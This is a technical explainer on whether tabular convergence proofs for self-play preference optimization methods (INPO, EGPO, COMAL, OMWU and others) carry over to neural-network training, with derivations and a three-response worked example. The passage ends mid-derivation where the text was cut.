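# Do tabular convergence proofs for self-play preference optimization hold when neural networks are trained?

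## The preference game and the two settings being compared

Self-play preference optimization methods fine-tune a language model on comparisons between its own answers. The model answers a prompt several times, a judge picks the better answers, and training makes those answers more probable and the worse ones less so. The updated model then writes the answers for the next cycle. Unlike other preference fine-tuning methods, these treat the model as a player in a two-player game and aim for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Several of the algorithms have proofs that training reaches such a policy. The proofs concern an idealized version of the game that is small enough to write down as a table, and their conclusions may not hold for a network with billions of parameters.

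### Preference fine-tuning

Developers first train a network to predict text and then refine it in a series of steps called post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists three usual components: supervised fine-tuning, in which the network imitates well-written answers; direct preference optimization (DPO); and reinforcement learning. DPO trains on triplets of a prompt, a preferred response and a less preferred one, and its loss falls as the network gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model of the same name, describes a recipe in which DPO comes straight after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also use comparisons. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the developers had the model write several responses to each prompt and had a second language model compare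 every pair.

Many methods, including DPO, assume that each response y has a single score r(y) and that these scores determine preferences. Under this Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Scores put all responses in one order, which rules out a preference cycle, in which majorities prefer b to a, c to b, and a to c. Cycles can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a third of the population ranks the responses c, b, a from best to worst, another third ranks them b, a, c, and the rest rank them a, c, b. Then two thirds prefer b to a, two thirds prefer c to b, and two thirds prefer a to c.

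*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; first posted in December 2023) drops the score and uses the comparisons themselves as the payoffs of a game. Later work on convergence largely keeps its definitions.

### The game and its equilibrium

For a prompt x, the preference probability P(y beats y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′. The probabilities in the two directions add up to one, and a response ties with itself at 1/2. A policy π is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, so a language model is a policy. Leaving out the prompt to keep the notation light, the win rate of one policy against another is

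P(π beats π′) = Σ_y Σ_y′ π(y) π′(y′) P(y beats y′),

and with many prompts one takes the average over them. In the preference game, each of two players submits a policy and receives its win rate against the other. The two payoffs always sum to one, which makes this a constant-sum game.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the preference game is symmetric, both players can use the same equilibrium policy π⋆, and it satisfies

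P(π⋆ beats π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π.

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, used an instance small enough to solve by hand. There is one prompt and there are three possible responses, with P(b beats a) = 0.9, P(c beats b) = 0.9 and P(a beats c) = 0.8. No single response is safe, since each loses heavily to one of the others, so the equilibrium has to mix. Write p_a, p_b and p_c for its probabilities. If all three are positive, each response must win exactly half the time against the mixture. A response that did better would be a profitable switch, and one that did worse would have to be offset by another that did better, because the mixture ties with itself. Counting each win rate as a margin above or below 1/2 gives three equations:

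- for a: −0.4 p_b + 0.3 p_c = 0
- for b: 0.4 p_a − 0.4 p_c = 0
- for c: −0.3 p_a + 0.4 p_b = 0

The equation for b gives p_a = p_c, and the equation for a gives p_b = (3/4)p_c. Since the probabilities sum to one, the equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Each response's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so b has the lowest probability because the margin between a and c is the smallest.

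### The duality gap

The duality gap expresses how far a policy is from equilibrium as the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain against it, counted for both players:

DualGap(π) = max_π′ P(π′ beats π) − min_π″ P(π beats π″).

By symmetry this equals 2 · max_π′ P(π′ beats π) − 1. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

A policy can have a high win rate against one opponent and still be far from equilibrium. The policy that always plays c beats b 90% of the time, but an opponent that always plays a beats it 80% of the time, so its duality gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policy that picks each of the three responses with probability 1/3 beats b exactly half the time, but the best opponent against it, which always plays c, wins only 53.3% of the time, so its gap is 0.067.

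With three responses, one can find the best opponent by checking each of them, but a language model has too many possible policies to search. Researchers can instead train an exploiter, a policy optimized only to beat one fixed policy. Its win rate gives a lower bound on the duality gap, because a better exploiter might exist.

### The KL-regularized game

Most practical algorithms add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the model from which training started. The KL-regularized game has the payoff

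V_β(π, π′) = P(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) measures how far π departs from the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty (some papers write τ). Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it: a model of people's preferences is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and developers may want to stay near a model that they know to be safe. They also proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. That equilibrium satisfies

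π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y beats π)/β),

so it tilts the reference toward responses that win. Putting V_β in place of the win rate in the duality gap gives a regularized duality gap, which is zero at this equilibrium.

The penalty changes the game's equilibrium. In the three-response game with reference policy (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and β = 0.1, solving the condition numerically gives roughly (0.275, 0.280, 0.445), which puts more weight on c and less on a than the original equilibrium does. Always playing c beats this policy 52.9% of the time, so the policy's duality gap in the original game is about 0.06. A convergence proof for the regularized game therefore shows convergence to a policy near the original equilibrium, and that policy can lose to some opponents more than half the time.

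### Mirror descent, the last iterate and the average

The basic update in this literature is the mirror descent step, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of its win rate and renormalizes:

πₜ₊₁(y) = πₜ(y) exp(η P(y beats πₜ)) / Zₜ.

Here η is the step size and Zₜ is the constant that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Each step picks the policy π that maximizes η P(π beats πₜ) − KL(π ‖ πₜ), which balances beating the current policy against staying close to it. For the regularized game, the update first subtracts β log(πₜ(y)/π_ref(y)) from each response's win rate.

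When the current policy gives responses a, b and c probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), they win against it 39%, 46% and 64% of the time. One step with η = 0.3 changes the probabilities to about (0.193, 0.494, 0.313). Response c gains because b is the most common response and c beats b. But as c becomes common, a becomes the strongest reply, and as a becomes common, b does. The probabilities can keep cycling this way without settling.

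Last-iterate convergence means that the final policy π_T approaches the equilibrium as the number of rounds T grows. Average-iterate convergence means only that the mixture (π₁ + … + π_T)/T does. Liu and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly on the three-response game and saw it jump between policies that put nearly all their probability on one response. If a run like this always played a in four of every eleven rounds, b in three and c in four, the average over those rounds would be exactly the equilibrium, with a duality gap of zero. But each individual policy would have a gap of 0.6 if it played c and 0.8 if it played a or b.

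To deploy the average policy, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random to answer each request. Only one model runs per request, but all of them must stay ready. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so the models from 18 rounds would take up nearly 290. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, call storing and running all historical models prohibitive, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) lists last-iterate convergence first among its requirements for the same reason. Averaging the networks' weights into one model takes little compute, but a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights, so the result is a different policy from the mixture. Munos and colleagues tested a moving average of weights as a first-order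 approximation to the mixture.

In practice, developers keep a single checkpoint, even when the theorem behind their method concerns the mixture. For example, the theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset et al., 2024) returns the uniform mixture of all iterates. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda et al., 2026) re-implements the practical version and evaluates individual checkpoints but not the mixture. It states that the practical procedure does not inherit the theoretical version's guarantees.

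### The proof and the training run

Most of the convergence proofs describe a tabular softmax policy, which has one free parameter θ_y for each response to each prompt:

π(y) = exp(θ_y) / Σ_y′ exp(θ_y′).

In the three-response game, a tabular policy has three parameters, one for each response. Raising θ_c makes c more likely relative to a and b without changing the odds between a and b. A language model instead uses function approximation, meaning its weights are shared across all prompts and responses, so changing them to favour one response alters the probabilities of many others.

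| | In the proof | In training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | A finite list | Any text the network can produce |
| Parameters | One per prompt and response | Weights shared by all of them |
| Win rates | Exact | Estimates from a few sampled responses |
| Preferences | Known for every pair | Labels from a judge |
| Each update | The exact solution | A few epochs of gradient descent at most |
| Rounds | As many as the theorem needs | A handful |

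The judge is a learned model that supplies the preference labels in place of people. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that most analyses assume the preference game is fixed and known, whereas in practice the payoffs can be learned only through costly comparisons. Zhou and colleagues regard some mismatch as inevitable when an algorithm designed for tables is used with a neural network, and they list faithfulness to the tabular version among the properties of a good method.

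### One outer round, from prompt to updated weights

An outer round is one cycle of sampling responses, labelling them and training on the labels to obtain the next policy. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Each round used a sixth of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 64,000 instructions.

A round starts with about 10,000 prompts. The current model writes five responses to each, at a sampling temperature of 0.8, which favours its more likely words but still allows variety. These five responses stand in for the whole distribution πₜ. The judge combines two published reward models, which are networks that score a single response. It converts each model's scores into a preference probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, then averages the two probabilities. In general, no single score per response can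 reproduce these averages. They still contain no preference cycles, because with equal weights one response is preferred to another with probability above one half exactly when the sum of its two scores is higher. Unequal weights can produce cycles, as Liu and colleagues show with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The researchers keep only the responses the judge ranks best and worst of the five, which gives one pair (y⁺, y⁻) per prompt.

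The pairs then enter a loss function from an earlier algorithm, Iterative Nash Policy Optimization (INPO). For each pair the loss is the square of

log[π(y⁺)/π(y⁻)] − ηβ log[π_ref(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁻)] − (1 − ηβ) log[πₜ(y⁺)/πₜ(y⁻)] − η/2.

In words, the new model's log-probability gap between the winner and the loser should exceed that of a blend of the current model and the reference by η/2. The method's appeal is that nobody has to estimate the win rate P(y beats πₜ), which does not appear in the expression. If the pairs were drawn at random from πₜ, the labels were drawn from the true preference probabilities, and training reached the exact minimum of the expected loss, the result would be the mirror descent step for the regularized game. Keeping only the best and worst of five already departs from that derivation.

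Gradient descent on this loss is the inner optimization. It makes one pass over the pairs in batches of 32, or roughly 300 small weight updates, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The final weights define πₜ₊₁, whether or not the loss is near its minimum. The next round begins with fresh prompts and new responses from the updated model. COMAL, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose, keeps the reference policy fixed for six rounds, which is one full pass through the prompts, and then replaces it with the current model. A round takes five to six hours on eight GPUs.

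Other groups carry out the same steps differently. Tsai and colleagues also sampled five responses per prompt, but added a sixth from GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI. In their main runs, GPT-4o scored all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. They paired a response that scored at least 5 with one that scored at least two points lower, but accepted a one-point margin when their own model's response beat GPT-4o's. They added some pairs from earlier rounds without rescoring them, and trained for one epoch with the DPO loss. Generating the responses took three to four hours on four GPUs, scoring them took about two hours, and training took six to eight.

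## What the tabular proofs establish and what they assume

When a preference game is small enough to write out as a table, and the win rates and updates are exact, the effect of each training step follows from algebra. Most of the proofs show whether a step raises or lowers the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy. In the three-response game, every step of plain mirror descent raises it.

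### Why plain mirror descent circles the equilibrium

Taking logarithms of the mirror descent step and averaging them over the equilibrium π⋆ gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) − η P(π⋆ beats πₜ) + log Zₜ.

In the three-response game, each response wins exactly half the time against π⋆, so π⋆ wins exactly half the time against every policy, and the middle term is always η/2. The constant Zₜ is the average of exp(η P(y beats πₜ)) over responses y drawn from πₜ. The average exponent is η/2 because πₜ ties with itself, and the exponential function is convex, so log Zₜ is at least η/2. It is strictly larger unless all the responses that πₜ can produce have the same win rate against πₜ. The divergence from the equilibrium therefore grows with every step, except at policies that the step leaves unchanged, which are the equilibrium itself and those that always play one response.

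The divergence grows slowly. Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 0.3, one step raises it by about 0.0004 from 0.122. Each step's increase is roughly η²/2 times the variance of the win rates, so a smaller step size brings the path closer to a closed loop but never makes the divergence shrink.

Near the equilibrium, the motion is almost linear. Each step multiplies the policy's deviation, written as a complex number, by 1 + iηω. Here ω measures how strongly the game rotates policies, and it is about 0.21 in this game. The multiplication turns the deviation through a small angle and lengthens it slightly. At η = 0.3, a full turn takes about 100 steps, during which the KL divergence grows by roughly half.

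### Why a KL penalty turns circling into contraction

For the regularized game, the update in logarithmic form is

log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1 − ηβ) log πₜ(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y beats πₜ) + constant.

Write π_β for the regularized equilibrium. The update leaves π_β unchanged, so the same equation holds with π_β in place of both πₜ and πₜ₊₁. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the reference policy:

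log[πₜ₊₁(y)/π_β(y)] = (1 − ηβ) log[πₜ(y)/π_β(y)] + η[P(y beats πₜ) − P(y beats π_β)] + constant.

The penalty thus shrinks the old deviation by the factor 1 − ηβ, and the game adds a push of its own. To see what the push does to the distance, multiply both sides by πₜ₊₁(y) − π_β(y) and sum over the responses. The constant disappears because both policies sum to one, and the logarithms combine into KL divergences. With Dₜ = KL(π_β ‖ πₜ) for the distance to equilibrium and Sₜ = KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) for the size of the step, the result is

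Dₜ₊₁ + ηβ KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ π_β) = (1 − ηβ)(Dₜ − Sₜ) + ηEₜ,

where

Eₜ = Σ_y [πₜ₊₁(y) − π_β(y)] · [P(y beats πₜ) − P(y beats πₜ₊₁)].

Most of the game's contribution cancels. It would cancel exactly if the update responded to the new policy πₜ₊₁ instead of the old policy πₜ, because each policy ties with itself and the two players' win rates against each other add up to one. Eₜ is the error from responding to the old policy.

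This error is small when the step is small. Every preference probability lies within 1/2 of one half, so replacing πₜ by πₜ₊₁ changes a response's win rate by at most half the total change in probabilities. Pinsker's inequality bounds the square of the total change between two distributions by twice their KL divergence. Together these give

Eₜ ≤ Sₜ/(2β) + (β/2) Dₜ₊₁.

Substituting this, and dropping the non-negative term ηβ KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ π_β), leaves

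(1 − ηβ/2) Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηβ) Dₜ − (1 − ηβ − η/(2β)) Sₜ.

If η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5), the coefficient of Sₜ is not negative and that term can go too. Since (1 − ηβ)/(1 − ηβ/2) is at most 1 − ηβ/2, it follows that

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηβ/2) Dₜ.

This is Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues. Their proof drops a factor of two when it applies Pinsker's inequality, but it also allows win rates to change twice as fast as they can, so the stated constants still hold. The condition on η keeps the out-of-date error smaller than the pull of the penalty. The largest permitted step goes to zero as β does, and without a penalty nothing stops the circling.

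With β = 0.1, the theorem allows step sizes up to η = 0.196. At that maximum, it guarantees that each step cuts the divergence by about 1%, or tenfold in 234 steps. The three-response game converges faster near its regularized equilibrium, where each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − ηβ + iηω. At η = 0.196, this cuts the divergence by nearly 4% per step, or tenfold in about 60 steps. By the same formula, steps near the equilibrium keep shrinking the deviation until η reaches almost 4.

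INPO's loss has this regularized step as its exact minimizer, so the theorem covers INPO in its idealized form. The theorem also gives a stronger guarantee than earlier work listed for this update. Zhou and colleagues list regularized mirror descent as converging only on average, at a rate of 1/T after T updates. They list a last-iterate rate of 1/T for INPO, but note that its proof assumes, without verification, that the policy stays close to the reference. But in their simulations, regularized mirror descent converged about as fast as their own faster method when β was large, as expected from the contraction.

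### Other routes to the regularized equilibrium

Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed along with the preference game, begins each step by blending the current policy with the reference:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ).

Nash-MD then takes a mirror descent step from the blended policy π̃ₜ, using win rates against π̃ₜ. Regularized mirror descent starts from the same blend but uses win rates against πₜ. According to Zhou and colleagues, the bound on Nash-MD's last iterate has two terms. One shrinks as (1 − ηβ)^T, and the other is proportional to η/β and does not shrink with T. Choosing a smaller η for a longer run reduces both terms and gives a rate of about 1/T.

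The part that does not shrink comes from the algorithm itself. Even at the regularized equilibrium, the blend generally differs from the equilibrium policy, so Nash-MD responds to a slightly wrong opponent and moves away. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with ten responses, Nash-MD converged quickly and then leveled off at a higher duality gap than their own method.

Their method, EGPO, reduces the out-of-date error directly. Each update first takes a trial step to a policy πₜ₊½. It then returns to πₜ and takes the real step using win rates against πₜ₊½, which is a better guess at where the opponent is going:

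θₜ₊½ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + η P(· beats πₜ)

θₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηβ)θₜ + ηβθ_ref + η P(· beats πₜ₊½).

With exact win rates, their Theorem 1 gives

KL(π_β ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − ηβ)^T KL(π_β ‖ π₀) for η ≤ 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1),

where |Y| is the number of possible responses; noisy win rates add a constant to the bound. A second theorem reaches the original game by making the penalty small. With a uniform reference policy and β = ε/(4 log |Y|), the final policy's duality gap in the original game falls to ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithms. The target has to be fixed in advance, because with β held constant the policy stops at the regularized equilibrium.

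### Moving the reference

Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO) and COMAL keep the penalty but move its centre. They solve the regularized game with the current policy as reference, make the solution the new reference, and repeat. If πₜ₊₁ is the exact equilibrium of the game with reference πₜ, then

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp(P(y beats πₜ₊₁)/β).

This is a mirror descent step of size 1/β in which the win rates are against the new policy instead of the old one. The algebra that showed plain mirror descent moving outward now gives

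KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π⋆ ‖ πₜ) − [P(π⋆ beats πₜ₊₁) − 1/2]/β − KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ).

Since π⋆ wins at least half the time against any policy, both subtracted terms are non-negative. The divergence from the original equilibrium therefore never grows, for any β.

Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues uses this to prove convergence. The steps πₜ₊₁ − πₜ must shrink to zero, because the KL divergences between successive policies sum to at most the starting distance. Any limit is therefore a policy that the update leaves unchanged. Such a policy need not be an equilibrium. For example, the update also leaves the policy that always plays c unchanged, because it cannot raise a response's probability from zero. The theorem excludes these cases by assuming that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the initial policy can produce.

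Under this full-support assumption, no response's probability can fall below p·exp(−D/p), where p is the smallest equilibrium probability and D is the starting divergence. In the three-response game, this bound is about 0.17. If the rarest response had an equilibrium probability of 0.001 and D were 1, the bound would be around 10⁻⁴³⁷. The proof holds because it needs only a positive bound, but it gives no convergence rate. Liu and colleagues think a rate that holds for all games is unlikely. They extend the theorem to inner games solved with shrinking error, whereas MPO's theorems, by their account, require exact solutions.

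Published summaries disagree about how fast MPO reaches the original equilibrium. Zhou and colleagues describe its convergence as asymptotic, while *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* lists about 1/δ² steps to a duality gap of δ. The two summaries may describe different uses of MPO, because keeping the reference fixed and choosing β proportional to δ would give a step count like 1/δ².

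### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods such as ONPO and Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Update (OMWU) extrapolate from the last two policies instead of taking a trial step. They replace P(y beats πₜ) in the mirror descent step with 2P(y beats πₜ) − P(y beats πₜ₋₁). Neither ONPO nor OMWU needs a penalty to approach the original equilibrium.

Sources classify ONPO differently. Zhou and colleagues and *Unregularized Linear Convergence* both list it as reaching a duality gap of ε in about 1/ε rounds, but only for the average policy. Liu and colleagues cite ONPO as part of the evidence that algorithms with provable last-iterate convergence work for language models. These descriptions are compatible if the 1/ε rate applies to the average policy and separate theorems about optimistic updates, which need further conditions, establish that the final policy converges.

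*Unregularized Linear Convergence* proves that OMWU's final policy converges to an equilibrium of the original game if a full-support equilibrium exists and η times the largest winning margin is below 1/2. After a burn-in phase, the divergence shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. In a symmetric three-response cycle, if the policy starts close to always playing one response, progress oscillates during the burn-in before it becomes steady. Someone who stopped the run early could easily conclude that the method never converges.

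The burn-in can be long because a policy may reach a balance among its common responses while a better response still has a tiny probability. Multiplicative updates raise that probability by a constant factor per step, so recovery takes about log(1/π(y)) / (ηm) steps, where m is the response's winning margin. A response with a probability of one in a million and a margin of 0.1 needs about 1,400 steps at η = 0.1.

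### Which constants are real

EGPO's step-size limit shrinks as the number of responses grows. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.01, η can be at most about 1/2,001, and each update reduces the bound by five parts in a million. Cutting the bound tenfold takes about 460,000 updates, each of which computes win rates twice. By the second theorem, bringing the duality gap of the original game to 0.01 would take about 160 million updates. Even 1,000 responses is very few, since a 1,000-word vocabulary allows 10³⁰⁰ possible 100-word answers.

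The first version of *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, May 2025) gives a convergence rate for its algorithm, Nash Mirror Prox, that does not depend on the number of responses. For β up to 1/2, the bound on the divergence from the regularized equilibrium shrinks in proportion to (1 + 2β)^(−K) after K updates. At β = 0.01, the bound falls tenfold roughly every 116 updates, about 4,000 times fewer than EGPO's theorem requires with 1,000 responses.

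Tiapkin and colleagues present this as an advantage over EGPO, but in exact tabular form the two algorithms are the same. Like EGPO, Nash Mirror Prox takes a trial step, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step. If its step parameter is s, setting EGPO's η to s/(β(1 + s)) reproduces both steps. The dependence on |Y| therefore comes from the proof, not from the algorithm.

The dependence on the number of responses, |Y|, enters through one lemma. Zhou and colleagues bound a product of two policy differences and the preference matrix by the matrix's largest row sum, which can be almost as large as |Y|. But the entries of a policy difference sum to zero, so subtracting 1/2 from every preference probability leaves the product unchanged. The product can then be bounded using the largest remaining entry, which is at most 1/2 in absolute value. With this tighter bound, η can be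 as large as 1/(β + 1/2), which gives the factor 1/(1 + 2β) that Tiapkin and colleagues found. The iteration count for a duality gap of 0.01 with 1,000 responses falls from 160 million to roughly 20,000. Zhou and colleagues' own simulations had already suggested that their limit on η was stricter than necessary. With ten responses and β = 0.1, they used η = 0.1, twice the limit, and EGPO still converged at a steady exponential rate.

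The dependence on β is better supported. For regularized mirror descent with the largest step size the proof allows, the bound gives about 23,000 updates for each tenfold cut in the divergence at β = 0.01, and this number grows as 1/β². The linear approximation of the three-response game gives the same growth. Even with the best η, each step multiplies the divergence by ω²/(β² + ω²), so making β ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many steps. EGPO evaluates the win rates a second time to look ahead, and the main theoretical gain is that the number of steps grows only as 1/β.

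OMWU's published constants are much larger. The bound on its burn-in grows as |Y|², as the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability, and as the inverse fourth power of another constant that depends on the game. Halving the smallest equilibrium probability multiplies the bound by 64. If the equilibrium spreads its weight evenly over 1,000 responses, the first two factors alone multiply to 10²⁴.

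In the same example, the exponential in an earlier analysis from 2020 would be about 10¹²⁰⁰⁰. A better proof replaced that exponential with the sixth power, and *Unregularized Linear Convergence* states that neither phase of the new analysis is tight, so the sixth power may be removable too.

However, no improvement in the analysis can give OMWU a single last-iterate convergence rate for all games. The same paper cites a 2024 result that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms that includes OMWU, even when each player has only two actions. Adding a small fixed penalty avoids this problem, but the final policy is then only close to the original game's equilibrium.

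### The full-support assumption

The full-support assumption that Liu and colleagues call mild is very restrictive for language, although it is weaker than the bounds on log-probabilities that some earlier proofs used. If one response to a prompt beats every other response more than half the time, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response, and the assumption fails. This always happens when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with distinct scores, so the theorems exclude the case that ordinary preference fine-tuning was designed for.

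Cyclic preferences do not guarantee that an equilibrium has full support either. If we add a fourth response to the three-response game, and it loses to each of the others 90% of the time, its equilibrium probability is zero. A language model with a softmax output gives every string a nonzero probability, including gibberish, so on almost any prompt the model's support includes responses with zero equilibrium probability.

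A full-support equilibrium also requires the matrix of winning margins to be singular, because every response must have a margin of zero against the equilibrium policy. With an even number of responses and randomly drawn margins, the matrix is singular with probability zero. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* tested the methods on ten-response games built around randomly drawn policies so that those policies were equilibria. OMWU converged linearly on all the tabular games, while methods with a penalty of β = 0.001 stopped at a duality gap set by β.

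The algorithms may converge when the assumption fails, but the theorems that rely on it do not guarantee this. For example, in a game with two responses where a beats b 90% of the time, even plain mirror descent converges, because the log-odds of a grow by 0.4η at every step. The theorems for the regularized game do not need the assumption, because π_β gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy does.

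### The three-response game in simulation

Liu and colleagues compared methods under nearly ideal conditions on the three-response game, which has a full-support equilibrium. They started each method from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with η = 0.3. For the methods that learn from labelled pairs, they drew enough samples per round that sampling error hardly mattered.

Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all cycled, for related reasons. DPO kept jumping between single responses because each round's comparisons favoured whichever response beats the current one. The exact minimizer of IPO (identity preference optimization) is the mirror descent step, so repeating it reproduces the outward spiral. SPPO (self-play preference optimization) approximates the same step by assuming that log Zₜ equals η/2. The true value at the starting policy differs from η/2 by only 0.0004, so SPPO's path closely resembled mirror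 descent's.

INPO with β = 0.1 converged to the regularized equilibrium, which has a duality gap of about 0.06 in the original game. Its step size of 0.3 is above the theorem's limit of 0.196 but well below the step size at which it would become unstable in this game.

COMAL used the same β and η and replaced the reference every 25 steps, 200 times. Its duality gap fell to around 10⁻¹¹. Near the equilibrium, 25 steps reduce the divergence from each regularized solution by only about three quarters, so the run converged without solving any of its inner games exactly.

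The theorems behind these results all assume a finite set of responses with a free parameter for each, exact win rates, and exact updates, except in the extensions to noise and inexact solutions already mentioned. Each theorem also makes its own additional assumptions.

| Method | What the final policy approaches | Rate | Added premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | Nothing, if preferences cycle as in the three-response game | Only the average converges | None |
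| Regularized mirror descent (INPO) | Regularized equilibrium | Factor 1 − ηβ/2 per step | η ≤ β/(β² + 0.5) |
| Nash-MD | A region around the regularized equilibrium, of size set by η/β | About 1/T with η tuned to T | η chosen for the length of the run |
| EGPO | Regularized equilibrium | Factor 1 − ηβ per update | η ≤ 1/(β + 2\|Y\| + 1) |
| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularized equilibrium | Factor 1/(1 + 2β) per update | β ≤ 1/2 |
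| ONPO | No guarantee listed; the average approaches the original equilibrium | About 1/ε rounds to a gap of ε | None listed |
| MPO | Original equilibrium | Asymptotic or about 1/δ², depending on the summary | Every regularized game solved exactly |
| COMAL | Original equilibrium | None given | Full-support equilibrium |
| OMWU | Original equilibrium | Linear after a burn-in | Full-support equilibrium; η times the largest margin below 1/2 |

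## Replacing the table with a neural network

A neural network computes the probabilities of all responses from the same weights, so a gradient step on those weights generally moves the policy in a different direction from the step in the tabular proofs.

### A policy with two weights

The three-response game is small enough to show the difference. Suppose the policy has two weights, u and v, and the softmax converts these three numbers (called logits) into probabilities:

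- a: u
- b: 2u + v
- c: 0

Every policy that gives all three responses positive probability corresponds to exactly one pair (u, v), so two weights can represent all of these policies. But responses a and b now share the weight u.

Suppose the policy is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and a small gradient step is taken to increase log π(a). In a table, each unit of step size raises the log-probability of a by 0.98 and lowers those of b and c by 0.32 and 0.12. With the two weights, the same kind of step raises the log-probability of a by only 0.29, lowers that of b by 0.41 and raises that of c by 0.49. More of the probability that b loses goes to c than to a.

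Sharing weights also changes the shape of the objective. Against a fixed opponent μ, a player in the regularized game minimizes

J(θ; μ) = P(μ beats π_θ) + β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref).

This objective is convex in the policy, because the first term is linear and the second is convex. A policy that no small change can improve is therefore the best response. But the objective is not convex in the weights. Suppose the opponent always plays b, and v is so negative that our policy almost never plays b. Leaving out the penalty, the opponent then wins with probability 0.1 + 0.8σ(u), which is 50% at u = 0 and 89.8% at u = 6. If this function were convex, its value at u = 3 would be at most the average of the two, 69.9%, but it is 86.2%. At u = 6 its slope in u is only about 0.002, although moving probability from a to c would still lower the opponent's win rate by 0.8 times the amount moved. The KL penalty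 also levels off there, so gradient descent can stall at a policy that loses about 90% of the time.

### The same loss on shared weights

To run EGPO on a network, Zhou and colleagues rewrite its updates as gradient steps on an IPO loss. For a pair of responses, let

Δ = log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π_θ(y′)/π_ref(y′)].

The loss is the average of (Δ − [P(y beats π) − P(y′ beats π)]/β)² over pairs drawn uniformly from all responses. Here π is the current policy for the trial step and the trial policy for the real step. In a table, the gradient of this loss gives exactly the regularized mirror descent direction, so no inner optimization is needed. This equivalence depends on having one free parameter per response. Zhou and colleagues leave function approximation to future work, even for policies whose logits are linear in the weights.

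The two-weight policy is linear in this sense, and the equivalence fails for it. Suppose the reference policy is the equilibrium (4/11, 3/11, 4/11), so that the regularized game has the same equilibrium for every β. Training starts close to the equilibrium and follows the gradient of this loss, with β = 0.01 and exact win rates. With small steps, a tabular policy spirals inward, and its deviation from equilibrium shrinks by about 26% per turn. With two weights, the deviation grows by about 29% per turn, however small the steps are. With this loss, the two-weight policy spirals inward only if β is above 0.0136. EGPO's trial step adds damping in proportion to the step size η, so it can also reverse the spiral, but only if η is above about 0.7.

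Drawing the pairs from the current policy instead of uniformly changes the result. Near the equilibrium, a gradient step of size γ changes the deviation δ of the weights by γ(S − βF)δ. The matrix S is antisymmetric, so Sδ is at right angles to δ and only rotates it. F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the log-probabilities of the policy's responses. To first order, the squared length of δ changes by −2γβ δᵀFδ, so it shrinks for any positive β if the steps are small enough and every direction in weight space affects the policy. With the two weights and β = 0.01, the deviation halves with every turn around the equilibrium.

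Game theorists call a game hidden convex-concave, or hidden monotone, when it has that property in the players' outputs but not in the weights that produce them. An algorithm can exploit this structure by computing the tabular update first and then fitting the network to it. If the network can represent the target and the fit is exact, the policy follows the tabular path no matter how the network shares its weights. INPO takes this approach, which requires an inner optimization in every round. EGPO avoids the inner optimization by taking single gradient steps, but their direction depends on the parameterization.

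### When the network cannot represent the equilibrium

Fixing v at zero leaves one weight, u. With w = e^u, the three probabilities are proportional to (w, w², 1), and no value of w gives the equilibrium. The smallest duality gap among these policies is about 0.02, at w ≈ 0.83.

Self-play does not find that policy. The policy with weight w beats the one with weight w′ more than half the time exactly when

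(w − w′) · [0.4(1 − w)(1 − w′) − 0.1] > 0.

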